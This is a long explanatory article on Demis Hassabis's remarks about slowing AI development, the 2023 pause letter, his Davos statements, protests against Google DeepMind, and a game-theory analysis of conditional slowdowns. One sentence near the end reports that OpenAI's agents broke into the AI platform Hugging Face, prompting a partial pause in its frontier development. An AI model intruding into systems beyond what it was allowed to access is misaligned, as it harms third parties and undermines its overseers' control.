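# Demis Hassabis on slowing AI development if everyone else slows too

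## Hassabis's early plan for AGI and his refusal to sign the 2023 pause letter

Demis Hassabis, the British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, has said that he would welcome slower progress towards human-level AI if rival companies and countries slowed down too. He said this most explicitly at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. People cite the remark because he was leading a company that helps to set the pace of AI development, yet would apparently prefer a slower pace.

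Researchers define artificial general intelligence (AGI) in many ways. Hassabis uses the term for a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human, and in January 2026 he gave even odds that somebody would build one by 2030, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg interview.

The "if" in Hassabis's remark is central to its meaning. In a *conditional slowdown*, a developer slows down only if the other developers who matter do the same, while in a *unilateral slowdown* it slows down whatever the others do. A *pause* is a halt to the development of more capable models, for a fixed time or until some condition holds. A pause can also be conditional or unilateral, which affects how to interpret Hassabis's reaction to the best-known proposal for one.

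### A plan for the laboratory

Hassabis came to AI through chess, video games and neuroscience. According to a January 2023 profile in TIME, he was the second-best chess player in the world for his age at twelve, and later took a doctorate in neuroscience to learn how the brain produces intelligence. He and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for about $500 million. Hassabis had turned down more money from Facebook, and told TIME he did so partly because Google would accept DeepMind's ethical red lines. In 2024 he shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he gave up the chief executive's job in August 2026, after model delays and a run of senior departures. He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of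 its parent company, Alphabet.

In April 2026 Hassabis described his original plan for AGI to the interviewer Cleo Abram, in a conversation that Versolexis transcribed. Researchers would approach the last stages of AGI slowly, understanding each step before taking the next, with the best scientists working together in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. He guessed that this might take "maybe a decade or even two decades longer". Meanwhile the labs would use the general algorithms they were developing to build systems for single purposes, so that the public could benefit straight away. DeepMind did this with AlphaFold. DeepMind used it to predict the structures of some 200 million proteins and put them in a free database, and Hassabis says that more than three million scientists now use the system.

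Delaying AGI would delay some cures, but Hassabis argued that many could still arrive on time with the help of narrow AI tools. The evidence for this is still incomplete. Five years after the AlphaFold database went up, he could tell Abram only that some drugs AlphaFold had helped with were in clinical trials.

Hassabis gave these accounts in 2026, decades after the plans they describe, and his memory may have made them neater. But he also discussed a pause in March 2022, before the race began in earnest, on *DeepMind: The Podcast*. The presenter, Hannah Fry, asked him whether DeepMind had a responsibility to "hit pause at any point", and he answered, "Potentially." He expected a grey zone shortly before AGI, in which systems would begin to have truly original ideas or choose their own problems. At that point, he said, the best thing might be "to pause the pushing of the performance of these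 systems" so that researchers could analyse them in minute detail and perhaps prove mathematically what their limits were. He had already talked to the mathematician Terence Tao about this, and he imagined the world's leading scientists assembling for the job like the Avengers.

Hassabis did not include the condition "if everyone else does" in that answer. Fry had asked about DeepMind, and a reader who commented on the excerpts asked whether Hassabis meant DeepMind alone or the whole field, which the exchange does not make clear. The same reader raised what seems a harder problem, that the plan works only if the strange signs appear early enough to leave time for the proofs. Another commenter doubted that Hassabis could stop anything, arguing that Google would ignore DeepMind's safety committee once a lot of money was at stake.

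Hassabis may have been able to leave the condition out partly because he had long hoped for a field without serious rivals. According to an account quoted by williamkiely on LessWrong, DeepMind arranged a secret meeting of philosophers and technologists in 2015, partly to bind potential competitors to a single project. Hassabis gave Elon Musk the honour of convening it. Musk listened to the presentations, then founded OpenAI with Sam Altman.

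By November 2022 Hassabis was thinking about his rivals. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he told TIME, reversing an old Facebook motto, and he compared some people in the field to experimentalists who don't realise that they are holding dangerous material. The interview took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as its author confirmed in Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. His remarks were therefore not a comment on the chatbot, although the profile came out in January 2023.

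The profile also describes an early case of the reasoning Hassabis later applied to slowing down. In early 2022 DeepMind published research, under the name Chinchilla, on how to get more capability out of the same amount of computing power. Its internal ethics board had discussed whether publication would help less scrupulous firms. DeepMind published anyway, in part, Hassabis said, because "we weren't the only people to know". He seems to have meant that keeping quiet alone would have achieved little. That may well have been true of Chinchilla, but the same could be said of nearly any restraint by a single lab.

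### How ChatGPT ended the plan

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. DeepMind had its own chatbot, Sparrow, and was considering a limited private test sometime in 2023, but first wanted to add features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources.

Hassabis told Abram that language had turned out to be much easier than even the optimists expected. He had thought that up to three more breakthroughs might be needed, but the transformer (a neural-network design from Google) and some reinforcement learning (training by reward) were enough. Several labs had systems of this kind and were very aware of their flaws. OpenAI scaled its system up and released it to the public, and Hassabis thinks that nobody, including OpenAI, foresaw how many people would want it.

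Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business (Fortune, August 2026). In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other AI research unit, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge. He had wanted to keep general systems in the laboratory for longer, but the new role made him responsible for getting them into products. "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will," he said of Google's position in an interview with Fortune in February 2026.

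This made the old plan unworkable. The plan was to build narrow tools first and general ones much later, but customers now wanted a general-purpose chatbot. The plan also needed time, and the frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) were in what Hassabis calls a "ferocious commercial pressure race", while the United States and China were also competing.

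He sees some benefits in the result. Progress is faster, the public can use technology perhaps three to six months behind what the labs have, and society gets used to AI gradually. He also told Abram that however good the in-house testing, developers can't fully understand their systems until millions of people have used them. This counts against his original plan, because developers who keep a system in the laboratory until they understand it give up one of the main ways of understanding it.

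### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) four months after ChatGPT's release. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

The pause would have stopped only training runs beyond GPT-4, which very few companies were capable of. Companies could have gone on selling their existing models, and most AI research would have continued. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) proposed using a threshold on the computation that goes into a training run to decide what counted as "more powerful". Labs and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable,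 and include all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly.

The Future of Life Institute's newsletter listed the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among those calling for the pause. The letter now has 31,810 signatures. Some early signatures were false, and the institute admitted that people had maliciously added names before it tightened its checks.

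Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Hassabis all declined to sign the letter. The institute believed that the labs "themselves would like a pause" but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Hassabis said something similar at Davos almost three years later.

### His reasons, and how well they hold up

Hassabis told Sebastian Mallaby why he didn't sign the letter. Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), draws on extensive interviews with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Hassabis was speaking in retrospect, so the passage, which williamkiely posted, may not include all his reasons at the time.

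His first objection was that only the signatories would have stopped, when "you need the whole world to pause, including China". This isn't quite fair to the letter, because the institute had asked all key actors to pause, with governments stepping in if they didn't, and a lab head could have signed while making clear that he would stop when the others did. The objection is stronger as a practical one, since nobody had a way to bring Chinese developers in. The institute replied that six months was too short for others to catch up. Perhaps that was right in 2023. But by January 2026 Hassabis was putting the leading Chinese companies "maybe only six months behind", in which case a six-month pause that China ignored could use up the entire lead (though he added that Chinese companies had yet to show they could innovate beyond the frontier). This is a reason to expect that the condition for a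 conditional slowdown will be hard to meet, but not an argument against slowing down if everyone else does.

He also asked, "Who would have monitored it?" The institute wanted a verifiable pause but named no inspector. It did call for governments to track large pools of computing power, and conceded that the wider set of measures would take longer than six months. The objection applies in full to a conditional slowdown, and probably weighs more there. A lab that slows down only if its competitors do needs a way to check that they have, and a slower pace is harder to check than a halt. An inspector can ask whether a company has started a training run above a certain size, but it's much less clear what to measure to establish that a company is going at two-thirds of its former speed.

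Hassabis also argued that a pause could have made things worse. He described a ten-year moratorium in which AI research slows but chips and data centres keep improving. On the day it ended, a programming prodigy in a garage would have a home computer as powerful as a data centre, and Hassabis said the race would then be "insane".

The letter asked for a six-month pause, but this argument is about a ten-year one. If, for illustration, a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, it would buy about 19% more after six months and 32 times as much after ten years. The argument therefore hardly applies to the letter Hassabis declined to sign, unless he expected the pause to be extended. Even a 32-fold increase would be far too small to fit a data centre with thousands of processors into a garage, though better algorithms might close some of the gap.

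There is a sound point under the exaggeration. If hardware improves while training stands still, progress may come in a jump when training resumes, and more people will be able to join in. The letter set no limit on chips or data centres. (Senator Bernie Sanders has since quoted it in support of a moratorium on new data centres, which, as williamkiely points out, is a different kind of moratorium from the one in the letter.)

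But this counts against any slowdown long enough to matter, including the one Hassabis says he wanted. If AGI had taken an extra decade or two, chips would presumably have kept improving, and the prodigy in the garage would still have turned up. A slowdown leaves less pent-up progress at the end than a halt does, because the leading labs keep advancing. But a slowdown alone doesn't limit the growing number of people who could catch up with them. To do that, the parties would have to restrict hardware as well, or use the time to agree on rules that bind latecomers.

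Hassabis's next remark helps the case for coordination. He saw some hope in the existing race because "there are only a few leading actors, and we all know each other", whereas after a long moratorium the world would be at the mercy of "random actors". The institute had also started from the premise that its call concerned a very small pool of companies. If the small number of companies makes an agreement possible, that is a reason to seek one early.

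Mallaby thinks "Hassabis had a point" and that a pause by itself would not have achieved much. He notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, also refused to sign the letter, because he thought anything less than a government ban on frontier development would be inadequate. So refusing to sign is poor evidence that someone opposed slowing down.

At the end of May 2023 Hassabis did sign a one-sentence statement on AI risk, along with some 350 others, including Bengio and the heads of most of the major labs. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not commit any lab to slowing down. Hassabis told Mallaby that he would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits, and that he expected things to go well "as long as we have the time to do it properly".

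## What Hassabis said about the pace of AI in 2025 and at Davos in January 2026

Hassabis spent much of 2025 calling for international cooperation on AI but said little about slowing down. In January 2026 he told two interviewers that slower progress might be a good thing, and told a third that he would advocate a pause if everyone else joined it.

### The interviews of 2025

In February 2025 Hassabis attended the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the United States and Britain refused to sign a communiqué on AI safety that critics already thought too weak. According to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, he argued that the more AI turns into a race, the harder it becomes to keep safe. He said rules had "to be international" and would work only if most nations accepted them, because otherwise nations would compete. He mentioned a discouraging precedent, "Just look at climate,"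 and had no specific recipe for getting nations to agree.

None of this commits Hassabis to a slowdown. Countries could, for example, agree on common safety tests and let companies go as fast as they liked between tests. But if racing makes AI more dangerous, a natural question is whether developers should race less, and the published interview doesn't include it.

In an April interview for TIME, Perrigo asked Hassabis what kept him up at night. Hassabis named international standards and cooperation, between companies and researchers as well as countries, "as we get towards the final steps of AGI". He thought AGI was perhaps five to ten years away and wasn't sure that society was ready. He wanted standards for how developers build AI systems, what goals they give them and how they deploy them, but did not mention how fast they build them.

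In the same interview, Hassabis gave one of his strongest arguments for hurrying. He said he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that something like AI was coming, and he compared it to the cavalry. He didn't expect people to organise collective action on climate change in time, so he thought technology would have to solve the problem. A slowdown would delay that help, and it would depend on the kind of collective action that he had stopped expecting on climate. He didn't tell Perrigo how he weighs the need for AI against the case for slowing down, though his old plan to build narrow tools like AlphaFold first is presumably part of the answer.

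In June, Steven Levy of WIRED asked Hassabis directly whether he would take a pause. Hassabis called the matter "still theoretical" and did not make the statement he would make to Bloomberg seven months later. He may have meant that the time for a pause had not come, since in 2022 he had said that time would come shortly before AGI, but he had just told TIME that the final steps were close.

In an August 2025 interview with the Guardian at DeepMind's London offices, Hassabis said that, given the choice, he would have kept AI "in the lab for longer" while researchers built more tools like AlphaFold and perhaps found a cure for cancer. *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* (Crouse, 2025) led with his forecast from the same interview that the change would also be perhaps ten times faster.

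Hannah Fry read this remark back to him in December on Google DeepMind's podcast, which Versolexis transcribed, and asked whether we had lost something by not taking the slower route. "I think we lost and gained something," he said. He said chatbots had set off a "pretty crazy race condition" among companies and even nation-states, which made rigorous science harder, but the race had also brought far more resources into the field and helped governments understand the technology. He had also always dreamed of building the kind of assistant chatbots were becoming. He thought his own lab was managing to race and do good science at the same time.

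Hassabis's verdict was mixed, and he wasn't asking anyone to go back. He also told Fry, "I live for competition," then added that there was much more at stake than the success of companies.

He was more pessimistic about cooperation. He thought the existing international institutions were fragmented and not very influential, and five to ten years is not long to build new ones. He could imagine two things that might change this. Ordinary people would notice AI products becoming more powerful, and eventually their governments would too. Or a rogue actor would cause an accident, which he hoped would be only "medium-sized", and this warning shot might be the moment to advocate international standards. He hoped it wouldn't take an accident. No one could ensure that an accident would be bad enough to move governments but small enough to recover from.

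Fry had asked him in 2022 about hitting pause. This time she didn't ask, and he didn't bring it up.

### A slower pace

In early 2026, before travelling to Davos, Hassabis talked to Semafor about the physical and commercial limits slowing AI progress. Memory chips were in short supply, and companies had stopped publishing some of the research they would once have shared. "Look, it may be a good thing that it's not as fast," he said, according to *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026). He said there was a lot to think through before AGI, from commercial questions to philosophical ones, and not much time.

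A memory shortage avoids the usual problem of one company slowing down alone, because its rivals have to buy memory too, though the shortage may not hurt them all equally. Hassabis also gives up nothing by welcoming a limit he can't remove. His remark is therefore decent evidence of what he would like, but little evidence of what he would give up for it.

On 20 January, Hassabis shared a stage in Davos with Anthropic's Dario Amodei in the session "The Day After AGI". The date comes from a photo caption in the World Economic Forum's *3 messages to young people from leaders at Davos* (2026). The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked Hassabis whether a popular backlash might push governments into doing stupid things. He said the fear was reasonable, then discussed competition between companies and between the United States and China, and the need for minimum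 international safety standards. He then said it might be good to have "a bit of a slightly slower pace" than he and Amodei were predicting, "even my timelines", so that society could get this right.

That wording comes from the World Economic Forum's published transcript, in which he adds that this would require some coordination. In Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), he ends the sentence with "that is hard". Speech-recognition software produced the Forum's transcript, so small differences like this are to be expected.

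Hassabis raised the pace of AI without being asked, so his remark is better evidence of his own preference than an answer to a leading question would be. The preference was modest, since he asked only for a "slightly" slower pace and his original plan would have taken a decade or two longer. Amodei thought AGI might be one to two years away and Hassabis said five to ten, so by "even my timelines" he meant that even his own, longer forecast left too little time.

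Later in the session, he gave a technical reason. He was sure the best minds would solve the problem of making AI safe if they had time to work together, but he said it would be much harder if they were split between competing projects.

Amodei agreed about the goal. "I wish we had five to 10 years," he said. When Minton Beddoes told him that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He proposed that the United States stop selling advanced chips to China. The competition would then be between him and Hassabis, he said, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

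Amodei and Hassabis would therefore meet the condition that everyone else slows down too in different ways. Amodei would reduce the number of competitors who matter until those left could agree among themselves, while Hassabis would include all of them in an agreement. Amodei's approach requires fewer parties to agree, but it works only if export controls hold China back, and it gives China little reason to join an agreement later. The approach Hassabis favours avoids that problem but needs the cooperation he had told Fry was harder than ever.

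Sources disagree about who made one remark at the end of the session. Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope AGI takes a little longer, and one of the men replied, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." She then closed the session by remarking that they could do something about it. The World Economic Forum and Digital Watch attribute the reply to Hassabis, while Versolexis and Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* attribute it to Amodei. It is safer not to quote the reply as Hassabis's without checking the recording, and he had already made the same point earlier.

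### "I think so"

Hassabis made the explicit statement in an interview with Emily Chang at Bloomberg House in Davos, which Stellar Moments also dates to 20 January. Robert Wright quoted the exchange at length in Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*. Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in the development of bigger models, "to give regulation time to catch up" and society time to adjust, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause.

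"I think so," he said.

He spent most of the rest of his answer on his old dream of an international CERN for AI, which would take the final steps to AGI. Philosophers, social scientists and economists would join the technologists to work out what people want from the technology and how all of humanity could benefit.

Under a CERN for AI, work on more capable models would continue in one place and more carefully, so it would differ from a pause. But the project would need something like a pause everywhere else, because if companies kept taking the final steps on their own, it would only add another competitor. Hassabis did not explain to Chang how companies would be persuaded or compelled to hand over the most valuable part of their business, or who would run the project. Minton Beddoes told the panel that such an organisation was "a million years from where we are".

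He then told Chang that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be pointless, saying "it's no use unless the whole world agrees". He immediately softened this to agreement on "some kind of minimum standards", which is much less than a halt. He added that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". Without it, he falls back on cooperation between the heads of the labs, according to Stellar Moments. He said he was on good terms with nearly all of them and cited work with Anthropic on safety and security. He had told Fry much the same in December, but added that some of the other lab heads don't get on with each other.

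The answer is partly consistent with his refusal to sign the 2023 letter. His main objection then was that others would carry on, and Chang's question assumed they wouldn't. But he had also argued that chips would keep improving during a long moratorium and make the race worse afterwards, which would happen even if every developer in the world stopped. Perhaps he had a short pause in mind, or no longer gave that argument much weight. Neither Chang's question nor Hassabis's reply specified a length.

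People disagreed about how much Hassabis's answer mattered. Mowshowitz (2026) collected many of the reactions in *AI #153*. Nate Soares, who has long argued that superhuman AI could kill everyone, praised Hassabis for acknowledging that the world should ideally stop racing. The commentator Deepfates thought that people had the answer backwards, and that Hassabis had said he would go "full speed ahead" because somebody would have to solve international coordination first. Mowshowitz replied that Hassabis does support coordination, but not enough to go first.

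Mowshowitz seems to be right about the wording, since someone who says he would back a pause if everyone joined has said more than someone who only predicts that they won't. But Deepfates is right that the statement changes nothing in practice for now. Nonzero makes a similar point, calling it "a pretty easy thing to say" when nobody expects the other players to agree soon.

Transformer describes the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. In the strict version of that game, each player does better by racing whatever the others do, so a lab would keep racing even if all its rivals stopped. Hassabis told Chang he would advocate stopping in that situation. If he meant it, his position is closer to an assurance game, in which everyone would rather slow down together than race, but nobody wants to be the only one who slows.

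Players in a prisoner's dilemma need penalties for cheating, while in an assurance game it may be enough for each to see that the others have really slowed. Chang wrote on social media that Hassabis would support a pause "if he knew all companies + countries would do it", and the word "knew" is important. An executive who planned to cheat would give Chang the same answer, so we can't tell from the interview which game Hassabis is playing. It would still be useful to hear the answer from his rivals, as Jeffrey Ladish, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, suggested when he put the question to Altman, Amodei and Musk.

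### The date, and four different claims

Some summaries place the pause remark in 2025. For example, Xony's *Demis Hassabis on AI Safety*, a machine-written profile, gives 2025 as the date of a statement that Hassabis would support a pause if competitors agreed, to let society and regulation catch up. The wording is very close to Chang's social media post, and the page lists the Semafor article of January 2026 among its sources. The profile appears to describe the Bloomberg interview and get the year wrong.

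Hassabis made no equally explicit statement in his 2025 interviews with Axios in February, TIME, WIRED, the Guardian or Fry. He gave other interviews that year, including to 60 Minutes, Lex Fridman, The Economist and Axios again in December, so an earlier version may still turn up. Current evidence dates the statement to January 2026.

| Date | Interview | What he said | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
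| February 2025 | Axios | Rules have "to be international" | Call for cooperation |
| April 2025 | TIME (Perrigo) | Cooperation in the final steps to AGI keeps him up at night | Call for cooperation |
| June 2025 | WIRED | A pause is "still theoretical" | No position |
| August 2025 | The Guardian | He would have left AI in the lab for longer | Regret |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind podcast | "We lost and gained something" | Regret, with benefits |
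| January 2026 | Semafor (Albergotti) | "It may be a good thing that it's not as fast" | Preference for a slower pace |
| 20 January 2026 | World Economic Forum panel | "A slightly slower pace", with coordination | Preference for a slower pace |
| 20 January 2026 | Bloomberg | "I think so" | Support for a universal pause |

People who retell these remarks tend to combine them. The regret is about a choice that has already been made, and a person could share it while thinking that slowing down now would be a mistake. The preference for a slower pace is about the present, but "slightly slower" is compatible with training larger models every year. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, wrote that Hassabis and Amodei would both "prefer a slow down or pause". On the panel both men talked about slowing down, but only Hassabis gave the answer about a pause, in a different interview.

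Xony also changes the condition Hassabis set for supporting a pause. It reports that he would support one if "major competitors" agreed, which might mean half a dozen companies, but Hassabis said the whole world would have to agree. The heads of a few companies could at least meet to discuss a pause, whereas a worldwide agreement would need governments.

When Chang asked Hassabis what he would advocate, he supported slowing down if everyone else did, but he spoke for himself and didn't say that Google DeepMind would stop. A hunger striker had earlier demanded that he say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if the other major companies agreed to, and Mowshowitz wrote after Davos that it turned out Hassabis agreed with this. It isn't clear that Hassabis could have promised that DeepMind would stop. Mowshowitz points out that he would need the backing of Google's chief executive,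 Sundar Pichai, and would presumably lose his job if he tried without it. Hassabis also didn't tell Chang how the labs might slow down together, though in July 2026 he proposed a body that could help to arrange it, as Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports.

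## The charge that Google DeepMind kept racing

Campaigners had protested outside Google DeepMind's London offices more than once before Hassabis gave his answer at Davos. Some accused the company of breaking a promise about safety testing. Others objected that it was building more capable models as fast as it could while its chief executive warned about the dangers of a race. The accusation about safety testing is less familiar, but it is probably better evidence of how far a promise to slow down could be trusted.

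### The safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 30 June 2025, the campaign group PauseAI held its biggest protest until then outside Google DeepMind's offices. The group wants a moratorium on frontier AI development until advanced systems are safe. Loubser reports in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* that the protesters staged a mock trial on the doorstep.

PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) accuses Google of breaking promises it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, where it and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Google promised to test its models rigorously, consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate" and be open about the process, including any government involvement. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model, without a safety report. PauseAI conceded that the models of the day weren't dangerous enough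 to cause mass destruction, but it worried about the precedent. It argued that a company that ignores its commitments while the risks are low is unlikely to keep them once competition gets fiercer.

UK parliamentarians made the same complaint in August in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which called the release "a troubling breach of trust". The letter had 60 signatories when it came out and now has 63. It asked Google to say what it counts as deployment, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name the government agencies and outside groups that test each model.

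Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quotes a Google spokesperson who said that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had been among the testers of Gemini 2.5. This directly answered a question Google had earlier refused to answer, but it came five months after the release. Google had published a six-page summary about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June.

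The dispute is partly about what counts as deploying a model. Google had labelled the model "experimental", and the campaigners replied that a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it. Two of their three requests were for a definition and a timetable, which suggests the commitments had left both fairly loose. A late report doesn't show that Google skipped the tests.

Still, the episode bears directly on a conditional slowdown. The Seoul commitments were a joint promise, so Google couldn't say that it was being asked to act alone. Publishing a report on time is also far easier than delaying a model, yet Google was late. Nolan notes that Meta's report on its Llama 4 model was about as thin, and that OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model. If several labs fell short on an easy promise within months of each other, a harder one would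 need much tighter terms.

### The hunger strikes and the marches

On 1 September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began another outside Google DeepMind, as The SF Standard (2025) reported. Reichstadter called on Anthropic to stop immediately, whatever anyone else did. But Trazzi asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same.

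Mikhail Samin, who criticised both hunger strikes online, thought the companies would not realistically give in to a few outsiders. Trazzi replied that his own request was reasonable given what Hassabis had already said about safety, and that he thought a company like Google DeepMind would agree to it. Four months later he wrote that Hassabis had "finally agreed that he would pause if everyone else also paused." This is a little generous, because Trazzi had asked what the company would do, and Hassabis had told Emily Chang only what he would advocate.

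PauseAI (2026) put it more carefully, saying that Hassabis supported a pause "in principle". On 28 February it helped bring more than 300 people to a protest in London to ask the heads of the other labs for the same support. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, expected about 140 people to march on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco the following month. He noted that Anthropic had just removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy.

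By July the marchers had a more exact demand, that every major lab's chief executive "publicly commit" to pausing if every other major lab in the world "credibly does the same". Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, says he joined because the elegance of this demand impressed him so much, and that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. These campaigners had largely stopped trying to persuade Hassabis and were using a stronger version of his answer to pressure his rivals.

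Other critics reject conditions altogether. When AI company employees and several lab leaders asked Washington that July for a way to slow AI down, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes him and calls this the charge of bad faith. The charge applies to anyone who runs a frontier lab and says he would like it to go slower, though Sinofsky wasn't writing about Hassabis in particular.

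### What Google did in the meantime

In early February 2025, Google revised its AI principles and removed a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the blog post presenting the new version, according to Fortune (2025). Ten days later, Axios published the interview in which he warned that a race makes AI harder to keep safe.

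When Hassabis sold DeepMind, he obtained a pledge that Google would never use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Perrigo asked him whether he had compromised for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," he said, adding that the world had become much more dangerous and that anyone could now download AI systems nearly as good as the best. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", meaning that benefits must still substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

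Google had kept its weapons pledge without waiting for its rivals to match it, and then dropped it. That is not the same as speeding up AI development, but the reasons Hassabis gave, a hostile world and technology that others have anyway, could equally be used to justify abandoning a slowdown.

Hassabis has been quite open about the lab's push for speed. In April 2026 he told the podcast 20VC that after the merger with Google Brain the lab had to return to its start-up roots and "be scrappier, be faster, ship things really quickly". The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026), which reports the interview, adds that Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend $175–185 billion in 2026. Not all of that is for training models, but a company preparing to slow down would be unlikely to roughly double its capital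 spending.

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, two months before Davos. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, writes that it outperformed every rival and pushed OpenAI to declare a "code red" of its own. So three years after ChatGPT had alarmed Google, Google was putting pressure on OpenAI as well as responding to pressure from others.

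Hassabis acknowledges the difficulty of balancing safety against what he called the most voracious competition in tech history. "I won't pretend that it's easy," he said in May 2026, though he thought Google managed it better than anyone else. Fast Company Middle East's *Demis Hassabis isn’t shying away from AI’s biggest questions* (2026) carried the interview, which was held on the occasion of a three-hour presentation of new Google products. He also predicted in the interview that AI could worsen chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats within about eighteen months.

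By then Google was falling behind. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed three release dates. Engineers told Nolan that the company had neglected AI coding while it defended its search business and chased OpenAI in chatbots. One described months of 60-hour weeks "because it is a race" and said people were burning out. Google replied that AI was intensely competitive and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work. In August the head of the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed Google's best released model behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. Google said Gemini 3.5 Pro was in testing, that it was working to improve its coding, and that the lab had already started on its next generation of models.

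So Google did slow down for part of 2026, but by accident, and it worked hard to undo it.

### Why a lab might race and still want to stop

This is consistent with what Hassabis said at Davos, because he never offered to slow down alone. A shopkeeper may sincerely want every shop in town to close on Sundays and still open his own while the others stay open. Sinofsky is right that the labs could just stop, but a lab that stopped alone would only take itself out of the race. Fortune (2026) reports that experts think a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing industry consensus on the same point.

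Whether the promise means anything depends on what a lab would do if its rivals slowed down. In a made-up example, two labs each choose to slow down or race, and the numbers stand for how good the result is for the lab that is choosing.

| | The other lab slows | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab slows** | 4 | 1 |
| **This lab races** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Suppose first that racing alone is worth 3, which makes this an assurance game. If the other lab races, a lab does better by racing too (2 against 1). If the other lab slows, it does better by slowing (4 against 3). The race can therefore end if each lab believes the other's promise to slow.

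If a lab thinks the other lab will slow down with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing is better when *p* is more than one half. With more rivals, the lab would need more confidence in each. If there were five, and slowing were better only when all five slowed too, a lab that judged each independently would need to be about 87% sure of every one.

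Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A lab does better by racing whether the other races (2 instead of 1) or slows (5 instead of 4). Trust doesn't help here, but a penalty that lowered a cheating lab's payoff by more than 1 would turn this game into the first one.

A lab whose rivals are racing will race whether or not its leader is sincere about slowing down if everyone else does. Google's fast releases are therefore poor evidence that Hassabis was insincere, and no evidence that he was sincere.

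There is some evidence about the other numbers. Google's accidental slowdown suggests that falling behind alone harms a lab. Its rivals didn't wait, and it lost several of its best-known researchers, partly because they were frustrated at being behind, though the employees who spoke to Nolan also mentioned aggressive poaching and the hope of getting rich at labs about to go public. Anthropic's experience with military contracts also suggests that a lab suffers when it holds back alone. It refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance when Google, OpenAI and others agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for classified work. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

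But a lab can slow down alone. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Google may also have less to lose by slowing than most labs. The head of Artificial Analysis told Nolan that leading on models was close to existential for OpenAI and Anthropic, but that Google could do very well without the best model because it has its own chips, cloud business and products. These points weaken the reply somewhat, at least for short or partial slowdowns.

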